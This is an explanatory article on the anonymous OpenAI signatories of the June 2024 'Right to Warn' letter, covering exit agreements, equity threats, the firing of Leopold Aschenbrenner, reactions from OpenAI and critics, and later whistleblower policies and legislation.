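# The anonymous OpenAI signatories of the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

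## The letter, the exit agreements behind it and the six unnamed signatories

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies building the most advanced AI systems to let staff speak openly about the dangers of those systems. Most of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and six of them did not give their names. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

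The six appear in the signature list only as "Anonymous", four of them "currently OpenAI" and two "formerly OpenAI". The other seven signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, still worked there. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees withheld their names, as did two of the seven former employees.

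Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. The comparison with the four at OpenAI is weak, because someone with no grievance against an employer takes a smaller risk by signing than someone whose employer is the main target. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's long blog post on the affair, *OpenAI #8* (2024), Nanda explained that the signature did not reflect any current complaint about Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and was partly meant to show that the appeal was not only about OpenAI.

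### What OpenAI staff learned in May 2024

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that employees earn in stages. The part already earned, called vested equity, was worth millions of dollars for many people at OpenAI. On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that departing employees stood to lose their vested equity unless they signed a nondisparagement agreement, which barred them for life from criticising the company, even using public information. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, Piper wrote in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

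Because of the secrecy clause, people still working at OpenAI had little chance of hearing about the terms from former colleagues. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong forum post by Adam Scholl and a co-author, quoted the clauses and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Anyone who broke the agreement became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. Scholl and his co-author first took the agreement to forbid any act that might hurt OpenAI's business. Three days before the Right to Warn letter came out with his name on it, Hilton argued that this reading was too broad and that the clause only stopped people from poaching OpenAI's business relationships. Scholl and his co-author conceded that he might be right. One former employee who had signed the agreement reported legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to hold up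 in court.

Few people leaving a job would have had time to get legal advice. Vox reviewed hundreds of pages of leaked documents for a second story and found two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. Former employees who asked for more time to consult a lawyer met resistance.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, by his account in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, this was about 85% of his family's net worth. He understood from the paperwork that he would lose the equity within 60 days.

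By refusing, he kept less freedom to speak than it might seem. The confidentiality agreement that he, like other staff, had signed on joining still forbade him to disclose OpenAI's non-public information. A former employee who had moved to METR, which evaluates AI models, explained in a comment on the *Canaries* post that a confidentiality agreement already covers any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so a nondisparagement agreement only matters for criticism based on public facts. Even if OpenAI dropped nondisparagement agreements entirely, its staff would still be unable to describe most of what worried them.

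OpenAI quickly retreated. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. The leaked documents made his claim not to have known hard to believe because, as Gizmodo reported, he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. On 22 May executives answered staff questions about the exit contract at a meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit contract, and told current staff the same. It also promised to remove the nondisparagement language from its exit papers and to release former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual",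 as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

Not all the messages individuals received matched this. In comments on the *Canaries* post, one person quoted an email from OpenAI saying it was "releasing you" from the nondisparagement provision. Another, who had left when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, had received only a statement that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". The former employee at METR had received both wordings, for different documents.

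A release ends the obligation, while a statement of intent leaves the contract in place and only describes what the company currently plans to do with it, and both its plans and its executives could change. Even the releases raised a doubt, because the original agreement allowed changes only in a document that both sides had signed, and an email from the personnel department may not qualify. Another former employee, once released, still hesitated to mention the release publicly because the secrecy clause seemed to survive, and wrote back to ask for permission. Some people did get releases, so Mowshowitz went too far in claiming that OpenAI had only ever disclaimed an intention to enforce. But someone deciding in late May whether to criticise the company had reason to check whether their own email was a release or only a statement of intent.

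### What a signatory could still lose

Saunders resigned in February 2024 and signed the exit agreement. In June he told TIME that OpenAI had said to him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. He still thought he might lose access to millions of dollars of vested equity for giving the interview. This was more because of how OpenAI staff converted equity into cash than because of the threat of cancellation, which the company had disowned.

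OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so employees could cash them in only through tender offers, occasional sales that the company arranged and controlled access to. In exit papers that CNBC reporters saw for *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), OpenAI warned departing staff that they would be ineligible for these sales unless they signed, and reserved the right to judge whether they had complied with company policies. In at least two past sales, it had let current employees sell up to $10 million each and former employees up to $2 million. Another corporate document let OpenAI buy out former employees at "fair market value" at any time. Staff had earlier been required to tell the tax authorities that the fair market value of their grants was zero.

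OpenAI replied that it had never bought anyone out at a price of zero and had offered all eligible current and former employees a chance to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. One former employee had written in late May to ask whether the company would ever exclude people from sales, and told CNBC that he got no answer. OpenAI equalised the sales limits and gave up the forced buyouts later in June, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Everyone who signed the Right to Warn letter on 4 June therefore did so under the old rules.

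For former employees, exclusion from share sales was probably the most concrete risk left. OpenAI could also have sued them for damages under the confidentiality agreement, or under an exit agreement from which it had not clearly released them, but that was less likely. The former employee at METR thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be totally against OpenAI's interests, and the publicity of May 2024 supports that view.

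A current employee could also lose their job and any unvested equity. The lifelong nondisparagement agreement came with the exit papers, so current staff would face it only when they left. The confidentiality agreement applied from the first day of employment, and breaching it could lead to both dismissal and a lawsuit. Exclusion from share sales was a future threat for current staff, but anyone with several years of vested equity would have had it in mind.

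A laboratory can also put pressure on people without a contract. The same former employee said it could show less enthusiasm for research collaborations, enforce confidentiality rules more strictly against one person, or make trouble for that person's friends who still work there. These pressures can be used on former employees as well as current ones, and outsiders can't easily observe them.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

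OpenAI staff also had reason to think about the April 2024 firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, first reported that OpenAI had fired him and a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview released on the same day as the Right to Warn letter. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his account that the trouble began with a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its secrets "egregiously insufficient". He shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members and received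 a formal warning from HR. Some months later, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI, his actions during the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

He said the leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, which he called normal practice at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can) by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he considered already public. He said OpenAI told him outright that it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, OpenAI fired him just before his first equity was due to vest, and he turned down close to $1 million of it by refusing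 to sign the exit papers.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said of the concerns he had raised that "this did not lead to his separation", in a New York Times report that The Star ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. The official reason was still the leaking of internal information, as Goldman reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* (2025). No public document settles which account is right.

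Which account is right may not have mattered much to a colleague deciding whether to sign. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him for taking a security problem to its board, while OpenAI says it was for sending outsiders a document, which he believed was harmless. In either case, a careful employee could have misjudged what was allowed. His interview did not cause the signatories to withhold their names, because they had already decided when it appeared. Until then, the public knew only that OpenAI had fired him over an alleged leak.

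### The argument and the four principles

The signatories made a general argument about AI companies and did not accuse OpenAI of any particular act. They said these companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, they argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent those employees from speaking to anyone except the company.

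The law did not fill the gap. Whistleblower protection, meaning law that forbids retaliation for certain reports, mostly covers reports of illegal acts. Much of what worried the signatories was legal, because nobody had yet regulated it. Their term "risk-related concern" takes in any worry about harm from AI, whether or not someone has broken a law. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

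1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitably expert independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let those people raise such concerns with the same recipients or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
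4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding and drew most of the later criticism, but short summaries tend to drop its conditions. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should raise concerns through an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. They wanted employees to remain free to go straight to the public only while no such process exists. A company could therefore greatly limit when the fourth principle applies by carrying out the second. The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is "adequate" or when it has "failed", and a company and a worried employee would probably disagree.

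The letter also did not define "verifiably anonymous". OpenAI already had an integrity hotline that it described as anonymous, but people who use such a channel normally have to trust the operator's claim. A verifiably anonymous process would let users check for themselves that the company cannot trace a report, for instance because an outside body runs the system or because independent experts can inspect how it works. Recipients such as regulators would also need some assurance that the writer works at the company, without learning which employee it is. Even then, technical design would do little to protect the writer if only a few people at the company knew the information in the report.

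### What is known about the missing names

The signatories wrote, "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and based this fear on "the history of such cases across the industry". Retaliation here means punishment for speaking, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of equity. The signatories did not say which of them were afraid, single out OpenAI or mention the missing names, although people often describe the letter as citing the anonymous signatures as proof of fear at OpenAI.

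Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told the New York Times that several current OpenAI employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation from the company. He was in a position to know, and nothing public contradicts him. But he was describing other people's motives, the newspaper paraphrased him, and his explanation covers only current employees. Nobody has publicly explained why two former employees withheld their names when five others in roughly the same position did not. Mowshowitz found the pattern "telling", but noted that the signatories were a small fraction of everyone who had worked at OpenAI.

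Press reports also differ on how many current and former OpenAI employees were involved. The Times described a group that included nine. The signature list has eleven. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also gives eleven, as does CNBC (2024), which counted four current employees and seven former ones. The Times did not explain its lower number, but either two late signatures or a narrower definition of the group would explain the difference.

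It is not publicly known how the organisers checked that the six were who they claimed to be. Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the effort together, according to an Associated Press report cited by AIWI, which acknowledges in its history of the letter that little has come out about how the group formed. Readers have to trust the named organisers, who had worked at OpenAI and were staking their reputations on the list. Their willingness to do so is decent evidence that the six were real, but it falls short of the standard the signatories wanted companies to meet. None of the six is known to have come forward since.

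The group had a lawyer, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School, who worked for free. Lessig had earlier advised Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who accused that company of putting profit ahead of safety, and he approached Kokotajlo after Vox's report on the exit agreements. A lawyer can confirm a client's employment while keeping the name secret, but there is no public record that Lessig did so for the unnamed signatories. *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) describes him as representing some of the people who signed. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients, up from ten a week earlier, and was examining "every legal option", including a lawsuit. Only seven former OpenAI employees had signed the letter, so at least eight of those clients had not, and his client list does not help to identify the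 unnamed signatories.

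## How OpenAI and others responded in June 2024

OpenAI replied the day the letter appeared. It told reporters that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) carried the fullest version of the statement, in which OpenAI added that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including "an anonymous integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*, a reprint of Bloomberg's story, reports that OpenAI also mentioned regular question sessions with the board and office hours with its leadership.

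On retaliation, a spokesperson pointed to the changes of late May and said that OpenAI had released all former employees from nondisparagement agreements. This was slightly exaggerated, since mutual agreements were an exception. According to Kelsey Piper, as quoted by Mowshowitz, people who had signed before 2019 also did not reliably get an email releasing them, though they could get a release by writing to HR.

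None of this helped current employees much, because the confidentiality agreement was what bound them, and OpenAI made no concessions on it. The company said that debate must not jeopardise the security of its technology, and that disclosures could reach "bad actors" and damage the United States' lead in AI.

OpenAI didn't mention the six missing names in any published version of its response. It didn't dispute that four of its own staff had signed, and it didn't promise to leave them alone. Its silence is weak evidence of anything, because discussing anonymous critics publicly may alarm them further. Still, OpenAI could easily have promised not to look for them.

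Google declined to comment to the New York Times, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Washington Post, whose story ran in Stars and Stripes.

### The integrity hotline and the second principle

OpenAI introduced its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to a later post by OpenAI (2026). The hotline therefore predated the letter and the scandal over exit agreements. The closest public text of its rules is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), dated October 2024, so the rules in June may have differed in detail.

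The hotline's web address belongs to EQS Group, which sells whistleblowing software, but OpenAI's own staff handle the reports. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams deal with possible violations of law or policy and pass certain categories to the board's audit committee. The signatories had asked for a process that reached the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Under the October rules, staff could contact government agencies themselves, but the hotline would not forward anonymous reports to them, and the rules did not provide for an independent organisation.

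The signatories also wanted the process to be open to former employees. OpenAI's October policy covered officers, employees and "extended workers", meaning contractors and similar workers. Under that definition, seven of the eleven OpenAI signatories could not have used the hotline.

A bigger gap concerned which worries staff could usefully report. OpenAI treated breaches of law or of its own safety policies as misconduct, which it promised to investigate. It sent objections to "business or policy decisions", including product launches and research plans, to the teams in charge of the subject. A researcher who thought a legal launch was too dangerous might therefore have seen the complaint go back to the people planning it. Many of the risk-related concerns the signatories had in mind were of this type.

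OpenAI forbade its personnel to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously. EQS Group promises that its system cannot trace users and keeps no record of their IP addresses or devices. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) states that the company has "no way to access the metadata" of anonymous reports. The signatories had asked for a *verifiably* anonymous process, but an employee could not check these promises. The promises may well be true, and an outside host makes them easier to believe than a form on OpenAI's own servers would.

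A simpler problem with the Safety and Security Committee was that Altman sat on it. Saunders told TIME that Altman felt the need to be on every body that might oversee him, "and nobody can say no to him". But OpenAI's new board had expressed full confidence in Altman, and two of its members called him "highly forthcoming". Even an employee who shared that opinion might hesitate to take a complaint about management to a committee that included the chief executive.

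### Joshua Achiam's objection

The most detailed objection came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist there and by 2026 its chief futurist, according to The American Bazaar (2026), addressed the signatories on X under his own name. He thought whistleblower protections had to exist in some form and the spirit of the letter was sensible. But he objected to the fourth principle, under which companies would not punish people for publicly sharing confidential information about risks once other processes had failed.

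Achiam argued that disclosing a leading laboratory's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions. He said the signatories wanted to give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. They could have asked for a narrower protection for discussing risk without revealing confidential material.

Achiam also thought the letter would damage an arrangement that had served safety researchers well. He wrote that staff at the leading laboratories had always been free to worry about AI in public, and talked "nonstop" about p(doom), their estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. The laboratories' leaders had allowed and even supported this, with "just one red line", which was sharing confidential information. Product teams let safety researchers into sensitive discussions because they trusted the researchers to keep quiet, and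 Achiam predicted that the teams would stop inviting anyone who reserved the right to go public.

"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories wanted, because they attached conditions, but Achiam's objection had some merit. The main condition was that people first use an adequate anonymous process, and by the signatories' standard OpenAI had none in June 2024. If the company had adopted the fourth principle that week, this condition would not have restrained anyone, and each employee would have had to judge what was necessary to disclose.

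His claim about a single red line is harder to accept. Mowshowitz doubted it, noting that current OpenAI employees never seemed to voice opinions close to his own in public. Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal, in his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives some support to that doubt. He says that, besides the alleged leak, OpenAI objected that he was "engaging on policy in a way they didn't like". As an example, it cited him telling outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that he expected artificial general intelligence to become a government project. He had thought such conversations were well within the company's norms. If his account is right, staff could get into trouble for expressing an opinion.

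Employees may find it hard to tell even which information is confidential. After OpenAI fired them in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni complained in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that colleagues were now "left guessing where the line is".

### The replies to Achiam

Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied to Achiam that colleagues there had included her in discussions of product launches to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop a launch. She said they did so because they did not want to launch something with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk.

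Askell's example is a good answer to the idea that product teams will always shut out people who might block their work. It doesn't fully answer Achiam, who also worried about researchers who lose an argument inside the company and then take it outside, whereas Askell described objecting internally. Her example also comes from a different company, where product teams may have had other incentives.

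Hilton explained why the signatories thought raising objections inside a company was not enough. He wrote that AI companies mostly reassure the public through voluntary commitments, and that outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company is keeping them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for testing models for severe risks. He thought the framework was well drafted, but that the teams carrying it out might get too little time to do the work properly, and that an employee who noticed this could raise it only with the company.

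Achiam's narrower proposal would do little to help that employee. If a team had four days for a test that needed four weeks, for example, that fact would be confidential, and without it the employee could report only a general worry about haste. OpenAI's hotline might have accepted the complaint as a report of a policy breach, but the company would then have been investigating itself.

Hilton also described a past threat to current employees in particular. Under OpenAI's sign-on agreements, staff could lose their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. He credited OpenAI for recently withdrawing the clause, but said employees could still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

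Mowshowitz agreed with parts of both positions. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he wished the signatories luck with the third, on a culture of open criticism. He thought the fourth went too far, though it did not amount to carte blanche. He argued that no company's promise not to retaliate would be credible and that the constant possibility of disclosure would do a lot of damage. He preferred that employees use a procedure inside the company and, if that failed, go to a regulator who could receive the information in confidence. As a last resort, he thought, someone who believed the danger was grave enough should break the rules and accept the consequences.

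He did distinguish firing someone who discloses secrets from suing or blacklisting them, and he thought it "highly reasonable" to ask companies to give up at least the last two. That seems a better place to draw the line than either Achiam's or the letter's, because a company can hardly keep employing someone it no longer trusts with secrets, but it does not need to sue or blacklist them.

The weakness of his last resort is that it depends on people willing to make a large personal sacrifice. Four current employees had just declined to put their names even to a letter that disclosed nothing. In Mowshowitz's summary, Saunders and Ziegler saw the fourth principle mainly as leverage, because OpenAI would probably not build a working internal procedure unless it faced consequences for failing to. This argument was stronger in June 2024 than it would be in a country with a functioning AI regulator,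 because there was no regulator to play the part Mowshowitz had in mind.

### Did the missing names show fear?

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Tolga Bilge thought it remarkable that four current OpenAI employees had signed at all, and took this as a sign that dissent remained in the company. He wrote that they had withheld their names "likely anticipating retaliation". Mowshowitz drew much the same conclusion but pointed out how few they were. Four people would have been about 0.5% of the 770 staff OpenAI had in November 2023.

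We can't infer how common fear was from the small number of signatories. Most employees may have disagreed with the letter or never heard of it before it came out. Some may have been too cautious to sign even anonymously, since they would have had to trust the organisers with their names. Nobody has published how many people the organisers approached.

Signing anonymously was also an option, so someone who expected a small chance of trouble, and thought their name would add little to a letter backed by Hinton and Bengio, had reason enough to leave it off. The four seem to have seen some risk in being identified, but their anonymity is little evidence of how large they thought it was.

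Beth Barnes, the former OpenAI employee at METR who commented on the exit agreements, wrote that many researchers at AI laboratories, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a small circle of trusted people. She said the threat of financial penalties had never affected her own decisions. The reasons she gave for holding back were confidentiality agreements, informal pressures, a general wish to be "researchers / neutral experts rather than an advocacy group", and a desire to be known for keeping agreements so that laboratories would trust her with confidential information.

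The informal pressures fit with what Bilge and Mowshowitz inferred, because a researcher can suffer badly without being fired. Achiam's post is evidence of such pressure, since he was a colleague telling the signatories in public that product staff would stop inviting people like them to meetings. He wrote it after they had signed, so it can't have influenced their decision, but a current employee could easily have predicted that some colleagues would react that way. Being left out of meetings would be a serious loss for someone whose work depends on seeing models before release, even if management did nothing.

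Wanting to seem neutral is a different motive because it need not involve fear of the company. A researcher might support the four principles but not want their later findings about OpenAI's models to look like campaigning. This could also apply to the two unnamed former employees.

Ziegler, one of the named signatories, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that he had not feared speaking out internally while he worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021. This is some evidence that OpenAI had not always been a frightening place to disagree, but it does not show what the company was like in 2024. Ziegler worked there before ChatGPT, when the company was much less commercial, and he was describing internal discussion rather than a public letter. Nanda, another named signatory, signed without any complaint against a current or former employer. The unnamed signatories may likewise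 have had no particular scandal to reveal, and their anonymity does not imply that they did.

The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that senior OpenAI leaders had raised fears of retaliation by Altman before the board removed him, as its story in Stars and Stripes recalled. If senior leaders were worried, it is not surprising that less senior staff would be too. Together with Kokotajlo's explanation, this makes fear of some kind of retaliation the most likely main reason the four current employees stayed anonymous, probably mixed with the professional caution that Barnes described. The public evidence is too thin to identify a main reason for the two former employees.

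### The staff letter of November 2023

Seven months earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had been willing to sign an open letter. After the board fired Altman on a Friday in November 2023, employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the decision. Nearly 600 had signed when Zahn's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (2023) reported on a copy of the letter. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the number at 747 out of 770 by the end of the following Monday.

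Those who signed the 2023 letter faced very different risks. They were supporting a popular chief executive alongside nearly all their colleagues, and Microsoft was offering them jobs if they failed. Many also had equity worth millions that depended on the company surviving, and Platformer's Casey Newton thought most of them preferred the fast-growing business that Altman was running. The risk fell on the 23 who had not signed, because their colleagues could see whose names were missing.

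Aschenbrenner told Patel that he never signed the staff letter, "despite pressure to do so". He agreed that the board should probably resign, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it. He said the two most senior people who did not sign were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike. Both had left OpenAI by June 2024.

Mowshowitz thought that if staff who refused to sign the letter supporting Altman were later frozen out, its near-unanimous support was meaningless, because many would have signed to protect themselves. But three departures are too few to show that OpenAI punished people for not signing, and Leike resigned in protest over safety.

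There is firmer evidence that some signatures did not mean what they seemed to. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then a board member, had helped remove Altman and sent the board a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", but he still signed the staff letter. In court in May 2026, he said he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed, as Fortune (2026) reported.

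The contrast between the two letters supports the idea that OpenAI staff considered the personal consequences of signing. It doesn't show how many of the 747 would have signed the Right to Warn letter if it had been safe, and it would be a mistake to treat them all as either loyal or intimidated.

### Too few details and too few names

Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, complained instead that the letter contained very little. The only specific allegation he found in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. He also criticized people who sign such letters for not connecting their fears to actual products and decisions, or describing what safe development would look like in practice.

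Newton acknowledged that the signatories were protesting against agreements that stopped them from giving details, so the lack of details is what one would expect if they were right. One would also expect it if they had nothing to tell. Later testimony helped Kokotajlo's side. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a federal court in Elon Musk's case against the company that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to a summary by NeuronFeed. This appears to be the same release as in the one allegation Newton could find, so that allegation seems to have had some basis, although Microsoft had denied it.

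Describing what careful development would involve requires no confidential information, so confidentiality does not excuse everything Newton objected to. Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Ziegler told the Associated Press that he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the leading companies to accept more oversight.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who directs Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, was harsher. In *The Open Letter*, he found it "baffling" that people who believed AI was dangerous had written about their contracts instead of the dangers. He cited the 1960 film *Spartacus*, in which the captured rebels stand up one after another to claim their leader's name, and told the signatories to start by standing up on their own. He added that they could write books if OpenAI took all their money.

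But seven of the thirteen had signed by name, and Kokotajlo and Saunders had both risked large sums to speak. Hammond also wrote as if all the signatories had left OpenAI, overlooking the four who still worked there and could lose their jobs. His best point, which Kokotajlo's case supports, is that a person who gives a name and accepts the consequences can achieve a great deal, as the collapse of the exit agreements had just shown. People who do this deserve admiration, but most people will not do it, so relying on them is a poor way to find out about dangerous technology.

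## Company rules and laws on employee speech since July 2024

Less than a month after the Right to Warn letter, one or more whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. Their lawyers' letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July 2024, does not reveal who they were or whether there was more than one, so we can learn nothing from it about the unnamed signatories.

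The complaint alleged that OpenAI's contracts broke an SEC rule against obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan listed the alleged breaches in a letter to Altman (U.S. Senate, 2024). The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Staff also had to keep the agreements secret and give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

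The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI was already changing its contracts, because they thought other AI companies would take notice. The agency had done this in 2015, when it sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement that KBR had agreed to correct. No SEC action against OpenAI has become public, according to AIWI. Even complete success would have helped only people who went to the authorities, because the rule does not protect someone who criticises a company in a newspaper or an open letter.

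### OpenAI's answers to Congress

On 22 July, five senators wrote to Altman about the contracts and OpenAI's safety commitments. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company had voided the nondisparagement provisions of all current and former employees. This went further than the company's promise in May, which had excepted mutual agreements. Kwon also wrote that the employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and let staff make disclosures to any government agency. He dated the Integrity Line to March 2024, though OpenAI later dated it to April. Warren and Trahan repeated several of his answers in their own letter on 8 August.

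Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. This was probably their best question, because an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement remains bound by it even if the company rewrites its handbook, which it can do at any time.

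They were less careful about the Right to Warn letter. They wrote that the group had announced it had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but this was Kokotajlo's personal reason for leaving and does not appear in the letter. They also wrote that Microsoft first denied that GPT-4 had been released early in India, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee's report and questions from the press.

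On 17 September, one of the letter's named signatories testified at a public Senate hearing. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, reproduced the full letter as an appendix and asked for a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees who report problems. He also gave details of a kind the letter had lacked, testifying that for long periods security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The hearing let him reach an authority and the public at the same time, a chance few employees get because a committee has to invite them.

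### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024 as a three-page document. The latest published version, from 12 January 2026, has 13 pages. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company, but it covers former employees only in the EU.

The main change is in how staff can object to decisions that are lawful but may be dangerous. Under the 2024 rules, objections to launches and research plans went back to the teams in charge. OpenAI now has a separate category of "AI Safety Concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society (OpenAI, 2026). This is similar to the letter's risk-related concern because neither requires a broken law. Examples include gaps in testing and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework. Staff can take such a concern to the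 compliance team, openly or through the hotline, which can pass it on to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

However, OpenAI does not promise to investigate these concerns. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it may conclude that they are. A researcher who thinks a test was too short could therefore be told that the people in charge had considered the matter. Sometimes that will be a fair answer, but the researcher cannot appeal it.

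OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and it defines retaliation to include isolating a person as well as dismissing or demoting them. As written, the policy covers some of the informal pressures that Barnes described in 2024. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a hostile manager could describe many kinds of punishment that way.

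Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI's definition of an outside authority covers regulators, law enforcement, Congress and other government bodies, but not journalists, independent researchers or the public. OpenAI also says that confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

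AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated the new version the most comprehensive policy of its kind at any leading AI company. AIWI counted 8 of its 13 recommendations about the old version as at least partly addressed. Its most serious remaining doubt was whether employees could enforce the promise against retaliation. American technology companies generally employ people "at will", which means they can dismiss them without giving a reason, and an internal policy creates a legal right only if it is written to do so.

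AIWI also warns that complaining internally may increase a person's risk. It cites research in which more than nine in ten retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had complained internally. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people probably complain to their employer first and so would make up most of the cases even if complaining externally were just as risky.

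### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, who would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, as Luskin explained in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security would be enough. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider this the bill's defining feature in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Koch helps to lead AIWI, which campaigns for such laws, but the point is sound. The signatories were troubled that protection was limited to reports of illegal acts, and the bill would remove that limit for reports made inside a company or to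 the government.

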